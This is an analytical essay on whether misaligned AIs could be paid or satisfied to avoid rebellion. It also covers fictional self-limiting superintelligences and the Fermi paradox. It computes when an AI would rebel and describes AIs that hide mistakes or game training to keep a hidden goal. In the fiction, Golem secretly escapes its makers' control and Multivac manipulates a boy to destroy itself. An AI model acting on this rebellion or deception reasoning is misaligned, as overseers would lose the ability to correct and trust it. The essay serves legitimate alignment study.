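Their most ambitious method adds payments to ordinary training. Suppose a task has a score between 0 and 1, and developers pay $69 for a score of 0.5, $230 for 0.9 and $461 for 0.99. With *a* at 0.01, the utility of each payment equals the score. An AI that learns to get the highest average score therefore learns to act as if it had the desired attitude to money. The method needs tasks with more than two possible scores, because otherwise every AI would try to maximize its chance of the higher payment.

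Dhoot and colleagues tested whether a written description of a character could make models risk-averse. They used four open models with 9 to 31 billion parameters, two Qwen and two Gemma. The description included statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid". They put it in the prompt of one copy of each model and trained another copy to respond the same way without the description. The training situations covered subjects such as personal finance and charity, but did not include simple choices between gambles with stated probabilities.

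The tests included such choices. In one, the model has $70,000 and must choose between two gambles:

| Gamble | Good result | Bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Safer | 86% chance of gaining $28,000 | 14% chance of losing $70,000 |
| Riskier | 78% chance of gaining $890,000 | 22% chance of losing $70,000 |

An agent with an *a* of 0.01 picks the safer gamble, although the riskier one pays far more on average.

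The Gemma models learned to choose almost as cautiously as the copies with the description in their prompts, while the Qwen models improved much less. But when Dhoot and colleagues changed the format, for instance by replacing percentages with words like "likely", the best Qwen versions made the right choice 90% and 95% of the time. Qwen models trained directly on gambles did so 46–57% of the time. For Gemma, direct training worked as well or better. All four models also became more inclined to choose immediate rewards. That could be a problem for the proposal, because an impatient AI would demand more for work that people could only pay for years later.

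These choices were imaginary, and a real chance to take over the world would be very different. Thornley and MacAskill propose training AIs on prizes below $1,000 and testing them on prizes of up to $100,000, but they acknowledge that a huge gap would remain. They report that in early experiments, risk aversion learned at low stakes carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to astronomical ones. They find this encouraging, partly because the desired attitude is simple and many degrees of risk aversion would work.

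Thornley and MacAskill also conjecture that training an AI to be risk-averse would change what it ultimately wants. A paperclip maximizer that could turn every dollar into the same number of paperclips would have no reason to be risk-averse about money. If training makes it risk-averse, its goal must have changed, unless it has become irrational or mistaken about what money can buy. But an AI that understood its situation could refuse small gambles just to pass the training, and keep its original goal to pursue later. Thornley and MacAskill hope to instil risk aversion before an AI can do this. They cite an experiment in which 32 examples were enough to make GPT-4o choose cautiously between gambles.

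### Stronger AIs, rival employers and fear of catastrophe

Payment might only delay a rebellion until an AI is stronger. An AI with an *a* of 0.01 that is certain to receive pay worth $800 has a utility of 0.9997, so it will rebel only if its chance of success is above 99.97%. A sufficiently powerful superintelligence might have a chance that high. It would probably rebel sooner, because payment can deter it only as far as it trusts people to pay. If it thinks there is a 95% chance that they will pay, it will rebel once its chance of success exceeds 95%, however much they offer.

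Thornley and MacAskill accept that payment would not restrain extremely powerful AIs. They hope that weaker ones would, in return for payment, reveal their misaligned goals or help people align later AIs. The delay would then be useful if people used it well. A failed early rebellion might alert the world more effectively than a quiet deal with an AI, but an early rebellion could also succeed.

If developers can hire such an AI cheaply, other people or AIs might be able to as well. Thornley and MacAskill answer that the AI would have more reason to trust its developers, who could build a record of keeping promises, while an outsider's offer might be a test. An AI that thought its developers were 51% likely to pay it $394 would turn down an outsider who offered it the universe but seemed only 50% likely to deliver. But this protection depends entirely on trust. If the AI thought the outsider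 was 60% likely to pay, an offer of about $180 would win it over.

The utility function also has no lower limit. Losing $2,000 from a starting point of zero would give the example AI a utility of about −485 million. It would therefore give up a near-certain fortune of any size to avoid a one in 100 million chance of that loss. If an AI were this risk-averse about human welfare, it might refuse an instruction that would almost certainly do great good, because of a tiny risk of a hellish future. It might also try to drive humanity extinct to make such a future impossible. Thornley and MacAskill therefore advise against combining this kind of risk aversion with a goal of maximizing welfare, and think it better suits an AI that follows instructions within set limits.

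Fear of catastrophe might seem to favour a takeover, since an AI in control could prevent disasters. In an example from Thornley and MacAskill, an AI loves blue paperclips and hates red ones, and there is a 20% chance that something will create 2,000 red ones. A successful rebellion would prevent this, while a payment of $394 would partly compensate the AI by letting it make 394 blue ones.

| Choice | Chance of red paperclips with no compensation | Chance of red paperclips with compensation |
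|---|---|---|
| Rebel, with a 50% chance of success | 10% | 0% |
| Cooperate, with a 51% chance of payment | 9.8% | 10.2% |

This AI considers the disaster about 51 times as bad without compensation as with it, so it narrowly prefers to cooperate. The example works because the AI can still use its compensation for something it values if the disaster happens. Compensation would be much less attractive if the disaster might also destroy the AI or whatever it had bought.

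### Giving AIs what they already want

Developers might not have to change an AI's preferences if some of them are already easy to satisfy. In Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, Alex Mallen compares such preferences to hunger. Good people get hungry, but almost anyone would lie or steal if they could not eat otherwise. An AI that wants high scores might hide its mistakes to get them. Developers could promise it a top score on every task where they don't catch it undermining their control, plus a small bonus for good work.

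Mallen suggests finding out how much is enough by offering an AI a choice between a guaranteed reward and, say, a 99% chance of whatever cheap thing it wants most. Developers would then adjust the guaranteed reward until the AI was roughly indifferent. When he tried a version of this on Claude Opus 4.6, the model generally denied having preferences. In one of two conversations, it reluctantly chose a donation to charity, which Mallen made.

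An AI that no longer had to seek high scores might do more honest work on tasks that people cannot easily check, but it might also become lazy. A more serious danger is that it also has an ambitious goal. If 90% of an AI's motivation is a desire for high scores and 10% is a desire for power, satisfying the first would leave the desire for power to drive its behavior, although it would still risk losing its scores if people caught it. Mallen doesn't expect satisfying an AI's desire for scores to restrain AIs that are vastly more powerful than humanity, or those that disbelieve their developers' promises.

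### When the agent wants its employer to suffer

Both proposals depend on finding something that the AI wants and people are willing to give. An AI that wanted to imprison and torment a few people would need very little energy, but nobody should give it people to torment. If this were its only goal, and developers refused to let it buy anything that served that goal, money would be worthless to it.

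A malign agent with other uses for money might still be impossible to pay off. Suppose money gives it the same utility as the AI in the earlier examples, at most 1, and harming humanity after a successful rebellion would add *H*. Cooperation can never be worth more than 1, while rebellion is worth about *p*(1 + *H*). No payment will be enough if

*p*(1 + *H*) > 1

With a 50% chance of success, this is true whenever *H* is greater than 1. With a 90% chance, an *H* of 0.12 is enough. The value of money has an upper limit. This makes an indifferent agent cheap to hire, but it also limits how far money can compensate a malign agent for leaving people unharmed.

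An agent that wants people to be worse off would have a further reason to reject a deal that benefits them, like the spiteful negotiators who could not agree on a split. Mallen lists motivations to cause direct harm, such as a desire to disable monitoring systems, among those that are hard to satisfy. An AI that only wanted to humiliate its opponents at chess may be an exception, because developers could supply it with programs that lost every game and felt nothing. That would not satisfy an AI that wanted its opponents to suffer and could tell that they did not.

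## Self-limiting superintelligences in fiction

Several writers have imagined superintelligences that leave humanity alone without being offered anything in return. Some refuse to rule, and others fall silent, go away or ask to die. Few have non-expansionist goals in the strict sense, because most hold back for a reason that could disappear. A useful test is whether the machine would still hold back if taking more became easy and served its goals.

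### A war computer that loses interest in war

The Polish writer Stanisław Lem gave the fullest portrait of a self-limiting superintelligence in "Golem XIV" (1981), which appears in English in his *Imaginary Magnitude*. It is written as a book published in 2047, with two lectures by the computer and commentary by people who knew it.

In the story, the United States spends $276 billion on computers meant to plan wars better than any general. The builders instill obedience to the president and loyalty to the national interest as something like instincts, which they expect to be harder to discard than beliefs. They don't teach the computers ethics. A professor named Patch warns that an advanced machine could question any principle its makers gave it and find a way round those it could not openly oppose, but officials ridicule him.

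Golem XII then refuses to work with a general after assessing his intelligence. Golem XIV, faced with the annual plans for nuclear attack, announces that it has no interest in American supremacy. It does not back down when the military threatens to dismantle it. Another computer, Honest Annie (short for "annihilator"), completes nine months of training and stops answering. The Pentagon eventually hands Golem XIV and Annie over to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where Golem gives lectures.

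This plot conflicts with Bostrom's argument that an agent will normally protect its terminal goal. If obedience had been Golem's terminal goal, greater intelligence would have made it better at obeying. A witness at the official inquiry says that the highest intelligence cannot be the humblest slave, but that only restates what happened. A simpler explanation is that the builders failed to make obedience a terminal goal.

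Golem also deceived its makers. A retired general complains in one of the prefaces that it secretly rebuilt itself until they could no longer control it. Golem admitted this to Congress, comparing itself to Daedalus, who did not tell King Minos what feathers and wax could do. People survived its escape only because of what it wanted afterwards.

### What Golem says about intelligence and purpose

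Golem wants to understand the world. Irving Creve, the MIT scientist who introduces the lectures, writes that it has no interest in power and shares only one trait with people, a "purely intellectual curiosity which nothing can restrain or destroy."

Golem's first lecture is about the human place in evolution. It treats the genetic code as primary and living things as the means of copying it. In its account, brains arose to run bodies that had become too complicated for the code to control directly, and they spread because they helped to pass the code on. Human intelligence was a by-product. Golem says that, as engineering, this is like setting out to make a shovel and producing a rocket. It adds that its own makers did much the same when the strategist they had funded turned out to be a philosopher.

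The other lecture explains why Golem does not behave like an animal. Animals had a survival instinct before they had intelligence, so their intelligence developed to serve survival. Golem argues that a machine can free intelligence from that role. It has no body to feed, no heritage to protect and no feelings, so it asks what else it can be but "a philosopher on the attack". It avoids a fixed personality because that would tie up part of its mind in a narrow range of concerns. It also says that a machine intelligence would not defend itself if people tried to destroy it.

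Golem is right that intelligence can exist without a terminal desire to survive, but an agent that wants to know where existence is leading has to keep existing to find out. Golem's actions fit this better than its words do. It prepared a rescue program before dangerously reconstructing its own mind, and it designed a shield against cosmic radiation for the roof of its building. MIT's specialists suspected it also wanted the extra space for growth.

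Lem gives Golem curiosity, the passion a philosopher would most like to find in a machine, but Golem's lack of instincts does not explain it. A mind without hunger or fear might want nothing at all, or it might want to make paperclips.

### Why Golem will not rule or rescue people

Golem imagines a child asking why it doesn't help humanity. If it made every nuclear weapon useless, people would go back to older weapons. If it banned those too, they could release particles that altered an enemy's genes, so that a nation declined over several generations without knowing it had been attacked. To prevent this, Golem would have to stop genetic engineering, which could also cure diseases. Eventually it would have to close every laboratory and patrol the whole world for people experimenting in basements. It concludes that the only way to save people is to change them.

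Golem leaves humans to decide whether to change and does not expect them to enjoy the choice. They could accept discoveries they would never understand from a higher intelligence, and remain children forever. They could rebuild themselves until they were no longer human. Or they could stay as they are and feel like prisoners.

Golem holds back because it judges that force would not work. It says that it refused to plan wars because the strategy was futile, "not out of a loathing for evil". Richard Popp, Creve's colleague, writes in the afterword that Golem thought forcing humanity into an ideal order would be as senseless as using violence to solve a problem in geometry. This reasoning protects people only as long as force remains futile, so a superintelligence that found an easy and reliable way to reshape them could accept Golem's whole argument and still do so.

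### The energy cost of philosophy

Golem may have no interest in power over people, but its plans require a great deal of energy. It describes a ladder of possible minds, interrupted by "zones of silence" in which a growing mind stops working and may never recover. Golem has crossed one zone and paused, partly because choosing any route upwards would mean giving up the others. Each step needs far more energy than the last. A mind in the twelfth zone would need an ocean to cool it, and one in the eighteenth would melt the continents.

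The physics is roughly right. The Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, and a mind that gave off the same amount of heat would raise the average surface temperature by more than 50 °C, killing everyone. In Golem's account, growing minds leave their planets before this happens. They form rings around stars, become something like stars themselves, and finally shrink to the edge of a black hole, where they can think with the most energy. Golem suggests that some of the violent events astronomers see are side effects of this work.

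Golem's curiosity drives it to expand. It would need a very large amount of resources, though possibly a finite amount, since it would not need a second star after falling into a black hole. Popp thinks Golem had to leave Earth because it physically could not grow any further there, which is less reassuring than if it had left out of respect for the inhabitants.

### Honest Annie and the flies

Annie is more advanced, and even Golem has trouble communicating with her. She needs no outside electricity because she can release nuclear energy by arranging her thoughts in the right way. Golem assures its audience that she could also do this at a distance and on a large scale.

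The Humanity Salvation Squad tries to blow up both machines with a truckload of dynamite. First the truck's brakes jam. Then a radio transmitter fails, two members catch meningitis, and a fire injures their replacements. Finally the dynamite explodes during loading and kills four people. Each accident happens further from MIT than the one before. The group then builds an atomic bomb, planning to blackmail the government into destroying the machines, but the machines fall silent before the group can carry out the threat.

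Popp believes, without proof, that Annie caused the accidents. He compares her to someone who brushes flies away and, when they keep coming back, gets up and swats them. He thinks Golem would have stopped the attackers without letting them notice a pattern. He also fears that successful blackmail might have ended in catastrophe. If Popp is right, Annie is an indifferent agent that killed four people even though she wanted nothing people have. Her limited wants kept people safe only as long as they were unable to interrupt her or didn't try to.

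A few hours after Golem's last lecture, at 2:10 a.m., both machines briefly use more electricity than usual and then none. Investigators find worn contacts and traces of radioactivity, and most conclude that the machines damaged their own hardware so that nobody could revive them. The press calls it suicide. Popp believes that they left, though he allows that they may have perished trying to climb higher. Lem.pl's *Golem XIV*, a summary on the author's official website, calls Golem's departure "inexplicable".

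Lem comments on the book in *Lem's opinion*, on the same site. He says that many of Golem's views on the accidental creation of humanity are his own, expressed "with more emphasis and pathos". But he rejects Golem's claim that human emotions are redundant, and says that nobody could seriously advocate abandoning humanity, as Golem does. He asks readers to take Golem's parting from humanity "with tongue in cheek", which is a good reason not to cite Golem as a forecast. Lem presents a narrower idea as a serious conclusion: a brain can be separated from a personality, and simulating a particular character would constrain Golem's mind.

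### A computer that wants to die

In Isaac Asimov's "All the Troubles of the World" (1958), the computer Multivac manages the economy and uses detailed personal records to predict crimes. It warns that Joseph Manners is about to commit a serious crime, and the authorities confine him to his home. When his teenage son Ben asks Multivac how to help, it gives him instructions that would destroy Multivac, though Ben doesn't know this. Officials stop him just in time. When one of them asks Multivac what it wants most, it answers that it wants to die.

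Multivac is a shutdown-seeking agent that cannot reach its own off switch, so it manipulates someone who can. It shows no desire to hurt anyone or acquire more resources. But because the world depends on it, its sudden destruction would have done enormous damage.

Asimov ends the story before the officials can find out whether death is Multivac's terminal goal. They think Multivac is tired of carrying everyone's troubles. If so, it wants death as an escape, and they might satisfy it by giving it less to do. If it wants death for its own sake, a lighter workload would not change that, and they would have to guard it permanently.

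### Minds that leave, and minds that stay

In Spike Jonze's film *Her* (2013), the machines leave people they are fond of. Theodore, a lonely professional letter writer, falls in love with Samantha, his computer's operating system. She later admits that she is talking to 8,316 others at the same time and is in love with 641 of them. The operating systems together write an upgrade that lets them run on something other than matter, and soon all leave. Samantha compares her life with Theodore to a book she loves, in which the spaces between the words have become almost infinite.

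Samantha, the AI in *Her*, does not have a goal of using few resources or staying out of human affairs. She leaves because people have become too slow for her and her interests have moved elsewhere. Her upgrade also means she no longer competes with people for computers and electricity. If she still needed them, her restraint would have depended much more on her affection for Theodore.

In Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, advanced civilizations and Minds can "Sublime", moving permanently to hidden dimensions where existence is supposed to be incomparably richer. In *Look to Windward* (2000), an AI built with none of its makers' cultural biases Sublimes at once. Most of the Culture's Minds stay because they are still interested in the ordinary universe and the people who live there.

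This reverses the usual fear about AI, since a superintelligence without human values disappears instead of taking over. Banks doesn't explain why it would disappear. A paperclip maximizer would have no reason to Sublime unless it could make more paperclips on the other side, so the rule holds only if every unbiased mind happens to want what the Sublime offers.

The Minds' own restraint has mixed motives. They could dominate far more of the galaxy than they do, and they spend much of their spare time exploring imaginary universes with different laws of physics. Their refusal to read people's thoughts seems to be a principle, since they shun the *Grey Area* for doing so. But they also send agents to steer less advanced societies, because they want those societies to flourish. Much of their restraint is a means to the same benevolent end, since they hold back when they expect interference to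 do harm.

Beings that have Sublimed can still be dangerous. In *Look to Windward*, Sublimed members of the Chelgrian species stay in contact with living Chelgrians, who believe that their war dead cannot enter heaven until an equal number of the Culture's citizens have died.

The Eschaton, in Charles Stross's *Singularity Sky* (2003), emerges from Earth's computer networks and scatters about nine tenths of humanity among distant planets. After that it mostly ignores them, but it enforces one rule, that nobody may violate causality within its past, because somebody could use a faster-than-light starship as a time machine and prevent it from ever existing. When a backward empire tries to send a fleet on a route that comes close to breaking the rule, an engineer working secretly for the Eschaton sabotages the fleet. The Eschaton is prepared to destroy inhabited worlds if such precautions fail.

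The Eschaton in Charles Stross's *Singularity Sky* has one rule, which forbids time travel that could undo its existence. The rule is instrumental because it serves the Eschaton's survival. The Eschaton tolerates everything else because nothing else threatens it, so it would probably add a second rule if someone found a new way to harm it. Stross explains why it guards against its enemies' time travel but says little about what it wants to survive for. Without knowing that, nobody in the novel can tell how long its tolerance will last.

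### What the stories leave out

A superintelligence that withdraws still needs something to run on and protection from whoever remains. Its departure also leaves room for a more ambitious successor. The table compares how each work handles these problems. It omits Multivac because it would need neither power nor protection after its death.

| Work | What the mind runs on | What protects it | Why no rival expands instead |
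|---|---|---|---|
| "Golem XIV" | Annie makes her own nuclear energy; their power source after leaving is unknown | Annie apparently stops attackers | Unknown |
| *Her* | Something other than matter | Unknown | Unknown |
| Culture novels | The Sublimed need nothing from the ordinary universe | Ordinary weapons cannot reach them | Civilizations that stay behind suppress runaway self-copying machines |
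| *Singularity Sky* | Unknown | Secret agents and the ban on time travel | The Eschaton could use time travel to stop a rival early |

Most of these writers solve the resource problem by inventing new physics. Annie's thoughts release energy, Samantha no longer needs matter, and the Sublime lies outside the ordinary universe. A real superintelligence that wanted to be left alone would still need a physical energy source, such as a power station or a star, and would then have to defend it.

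A larger gap is the absence of rival superintelligences. In *Her*, the company that sold the operating systems presumably still has its designs and customers, and could try to build a version that stays. If each new superintelligence has a 90% chance of leaving quietly, the chance that 20 in a row will leave quietly is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Jonze avoids this problem by having every operating system leave together. Banks takes it more seriously. His galaxy stays habitable because some powerful minds choose to stay and deal with the machines that would otherwise consume it.

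## Whether expansionist agents would crowd out restrained ones

Even if most superintelligences wanted little, the few that wanted a lot could end up with nearly everything. Suppose one lineage of agents starts with 1% of all resources and increases its holdings by 2% a year, while another starts with 99% and never grows. They draw level when

0.01 × 1.02^*t* = 0.99, or *t* = ln 99 / ln 1.02 ≈ 232 years

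After another 232 years, the growing lineage has 99 times as much as the static one. This selection argument works even if instrumental convergence is false and hardly any goals require resources. It would be stronger if agents with modest goals never tried to become superintelligent.

In this example, the static lineage's share falls from 99% to 1%, but it holds exactly as much as before. To crowd it out, the growing lineage would have to use up the unclaimed resources and then win a fight for the static lineage's holdings. Growth of 2% a year also could not last long. It would multiply the growing lineage's holdings by 10⁸⁶ in ten thousand years, but the volume of space that anyone can reach grows at most with the cube of time, because nothing travels faster than light.

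### Selection on Earth and at the frontier

Selection could begin long before any AI left the Earth. Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law, and a rival tells its AI only to avoid getting caught. The rival's AI has the same options and a few more, so it will sometimes earn more, and other companies may copy it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns of this kind of selection where developers judge agents against one another, or where agents compete for a limited resource. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that trade-offs between safety and growth, and new opportunities for blackmail, could favour the least conscientious actors.

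Heylighen disagrees, arguing that animals evolved a drive to acquire resources because they had to compete for them, whereas people select AIs for being useful. He therefore expects AIs to become submissive and flattering, and is more worried that they will confirm their users' unhealthy beliefs. This fits today's chatbots well, but if a company or an army wants to outgrow its rivals, the most acquisitive AI may be the most useful to it.

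In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) modelled how selection would affect colonists spreading through space. They send out "seeds", which land at "oases" such as stars, grow there and launch more seeds. The colonists have varied values and act independently. Nobody can enforce a claim to an empty oasis, so the first seed to land keeps it.

Suppose the colonists at the front launch a million seeds from each oasis, and ten survive to found new colonies. Some colonists could launch earlier or fly faster, lose more seeds on the way and still replace themselves. Their descendants would pull ahead and become the new front. This can continue until nobody can go faster without dying out, at which point an average of only one seed from each oasis survives. Tougher seeds are then extremely valuable. If one seed in a trillion survives a journey, halving the rate at which seeds are destroyed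 raises this to one in a million, and halving the rate again raises it to one in a thousand.

Hanson compares the result of a colonization race to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the trunks. Colonists who fall behind hurry to catch up instead of building anything that lasts. An agent that stopped to pursue its terminal goal, whether making paperclips or tormenting others, would lose its place at the front.

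But they could put these projects off. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* describes groups that compete as hard as everyone else at first and pursue their own values once they are safe. A space probe could carry instructions for this in a tiny part of its memory. If the extra weight slowed it by one part in a trillion, it would be only a hundredth of a light-year behind after 10 billion light-years. The expansion of the universe limits how far anyone can go, so the faster probes would run out of room before their lead mattered. An agent that wanted to fill galaxies with happy people, or with victims, could therefore keep up with one that only wanted to spread.

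Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, question whether there would be enough generations for selection to have much effect. Probes could fly straight to distant galaxies instead of hopping from star to star, leaving as few as two steps between the original civilization and each of its colonies. *Space races* points out that this plan is not designed for speed, so competition within a civilization might lead it to choose a different one.

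### How restrained agents could hold their ground

A single superintelligence that controlled everything would face no selection, because it would have no competitors. To stay in that position, it would have to keep its own copies from developing new goals and competing with one another. It could store its goal in three places and correct any version that differed from the other two. If each version had an independent one-in-a-million chance of an error between checks, the chance of two or more failing together would be about three in a trillion. Such an agent could be content with one planet indefinitely, but it would have to control a much larger region, because it would need to watch every other planet where a rival might appear.

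Without a single ruler, whether expansionist agents crowd out restrained ones depends largely on cooperation. Hanson (2008) argues that the "personalities" of our descendants will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for one in which competition produces a world almost nobody would have chosen. He gives the spread of farming as a historical example. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but their land fed more people, so they tended to win when the two fought over territory.

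Assadi lists three things that could prevent such a future: a world government, strong agreements between several powers, or a strong advantage for defenders. If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of them, its probability is at least

P(no government) × P(no agreements, given no government) × P(no defensive advantage, given neither)

If each of the three safeguards has a 50% chance of failing when the earlier ones have failed, the chance that all three fail is 12.5%. To put that chance below 1%, someone would have to think that each safeguard had nearly an 80% chance of working even if the earlier ones had failed. Assadi assumes only that nobody would have chosen an evolutionary future, not that it would be bad.

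AI could make agreements easier. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, AI delegates could share secrets during a negotiation and then forget everything except the deal. Rivals might also build machines together to enforce their treaties, but they would have to trust the code. Assadi recalls a 2015 contest to write a program that secretly cheated while appearing to verify nuclear warheads. The winning program could be made to accept an object containing very little fissile material as a warhead.

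Defence might protect restrained agents without anyone's agreement. Some hunter-gatherers on remote islands, perhaps including the Andamanese, kept their way of life because farmers had no ships that could reach them. But such an advantage can run out. Even if the static lineage could hold off an attacker with a hundred times its resources, the growing lineage would reach that size only about 233 years after the two were equal.

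The growing lineage might still not attack, because even a war it could win might use more resources than it gained. An agent that wants stars for their energy will not use two stars' worth of energy to capture one, however many it owns, unless it fears the occupant. A spiteful agent might attack anyway. Restrained agents are therefore safer among indifferent expansionists than among malign ones, provided that conquest uses more energy than it yields.

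Fear could also make restrained agents expand. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that a civilization with no use for other galaxies might fill them with "police probes" to stop its own dissidents from escaping or to keep rivals from getting there first. They estimate that the launch would take at most about six hours of the Sun's energy, roughly one part in seven trillion of what the Sun will give off in the next five billion years. Even a one in a trillion chance of saving all that energy would therefore justify the launch. Each civilization might prefer an untouched universe and still launch because it expects the others to reason the same way.

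Such an agent would spread as far as a paperclip maximizer but use far fewer resources. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) describes civilizations that settle new star systems without dismantling planets or enclosing stars, take a small fraction of local resources, and avoid worlds with life. People might hardly notice such an agent nearby until they tried to build something it considered dangerous.

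### The empty sky as evidence

If expansion takes few resources and selection favours it, older civilizations should have spread widely through space by now, but astronomers have found no sign of them. This is the Fermi paradox, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked in 1950 where everybody was.

Armstrong and Sandberg make the puzzle harder by describing how humans could take Mercury apart in about 31 years and use the material to surround the Sun with solar collectors. The collectors would power the launch of self-copying machines, each weighing 30 grams and carrying a rocket to slow it down on arrival. The table shows their calculations for three kinds of rocket.

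| Rocket | Launch speed, as a share of light speed | Galaxies within reach | Time to collect the launch energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| Nuclear fusion | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 99% | 4.1 billion | 2 hours 20 minutes |

With 500-tonne machines and fusion rockets, collecting the energy would take 11,400 years, still a short time on a cosmic scale. The weakest assumptions are about the rockets' efficiency and the amount of dust between galaxies. If the figures are roughly right, a civilization in any of about 2.6 million galaxies could have set out two billion years ago at half the speed of light and reached ours by now.

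Advanced civilizations may not want to expand. Ćirković (2008), in *Against the Empire*, contrasts an "empire-state", which colonizes without limit, with a "city-state", which stays compact and makes better use of what it has. He argues that people expand largely for biological reasons, such as producing more offspring, that would not apply to a civilization of machines. Long distances would also slow communication across an empire. A star converts less than 1% of its mass into energy by fusion, and the gravity of its remains offers at least ten times as much, so a city-state could live at home for an extremely long time. An efficient civilization would also be hard to see because it would waste little energy as escaping light.

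The argument from biology is the weakest of these, because a paperclip maximizer would expand despite having no offspring to provide for. Ćirković is right to consider the empty sky only weak support for the city-state, since a single exception would be enough to fill the sky. If a million civilizations decide independently, each must have at least a 99.99993% chance of staying at home for there to be an even chance that they all do. Total utilitarians, some religious groups and space enthusiasts might want to expand even if no one around them did. Ćirković acknowledges this objection to city-state explanations in *Fermi's Paradox* (2009).

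City-states might avoid being crowded out by containing any neighbour that tried to build an empire. But they would then have to watch the whole region in which one might arise. An account based on universal restraint then becomes one based on policing, which requires at least one civilization to have spread far enough to do it.

Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, propose that advanced civilizations have already expanded and are now asleep. They call this aestivation, the word for sleeping through a hot summer. Erasing one bit of information at temperature *T* requires at least

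*E* = *kT* ln 2

of energy, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. The background radiation that fills space is now at about 3 kelvin, and in roughly 1.4 trillion years the temperature will approach a floor of about 3 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin. A civilization that saved its energy until then could do about 10³⁰ times as much computing. The sleepers would be patient but not modest, since they would have seized their territory first. Sandberg and colleagues note that civilizations with bounded utility might instead wait at home, but this would not explain the silence, because it would not stop more impatient ones from expanding.

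Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reply that the calculation assumes a computer must release its waste heat into the background radiation, when it could use other matter instead. Two objects at different temperatures can power an engine that erases bits until their temperatures are equal, and the number of bits does not depend on how cold the rest of space is. Until a civilization has taken control of all the matter it can reach and used up every such temperature difference, it therefore has no reason to wait. The cooling of space gives it a further reason to expand, because it can enclose some of today's radiation and use the contrast with colder objects later. If Bennett and colleagues are right, civilizations that want to compute as much as possible should be active now, and aestivation does not explain why astronomers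 cannot see them.

The lack of any sign of alien civilizations may not need an explanation based on anyone's goals. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) argues that the paradox comes from treating guesses as known values. In a simplified example, the chance that a civilization arises at a star is the product of nine factors, each of which could be anything from 0 to 0.2. Using the middle value of 0.1 for all nine gives a chance of one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilizations, and the chance that it has none is 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But if the factors are drawn at random from the whole range, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time, because a few low values are enough to make civilizations extremely rare.

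Combining published guesses for each factor in the Drake equation gives about a 30% chance that humans are alone in the galaxy and a 10% chance that they are alone in the observable universe. These guesses greatly understate the scientific uncertainty, especially about how easily life begins. When Sandberg and colleagues used their own estimates of that uncertainty and accounted for the fact that no other civilizations have been detected, the chances rose to 53–99.6% for the galaxy and 39–85% for the observable universe.

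This makes the empty sky weak evidence of restraint. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to the idea that every advanced civilization restrains itself, in which case silence is certain. If they think there would otherwise be a 40% chance of silence, because humans might be alone, then seeing an empty sky should raise their 1% to

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.4) ≈ 2.5%

If the chance of being alone really were 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴, the same observation would make universal restraint almost certain.

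Expansion could also be under way without being visible. If a civilization a billion light-years away launched probes at 99% of the speed of light, they would arrive only about 10 million years after the first light from their departure, ignoring the expansion of space. Hanson's wildfire would leave large quiet regions behind it, with an occasional untouched star like the Sun, though he predicts a visible wall of activity somewhere further away. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* concludes that the silence is evidence only against civilizations that use energy on the scale of galaxies and give off much waste heat. A paperclip maximizer in a nearby galaxy would probably fit that description, but a network of police probes would not.
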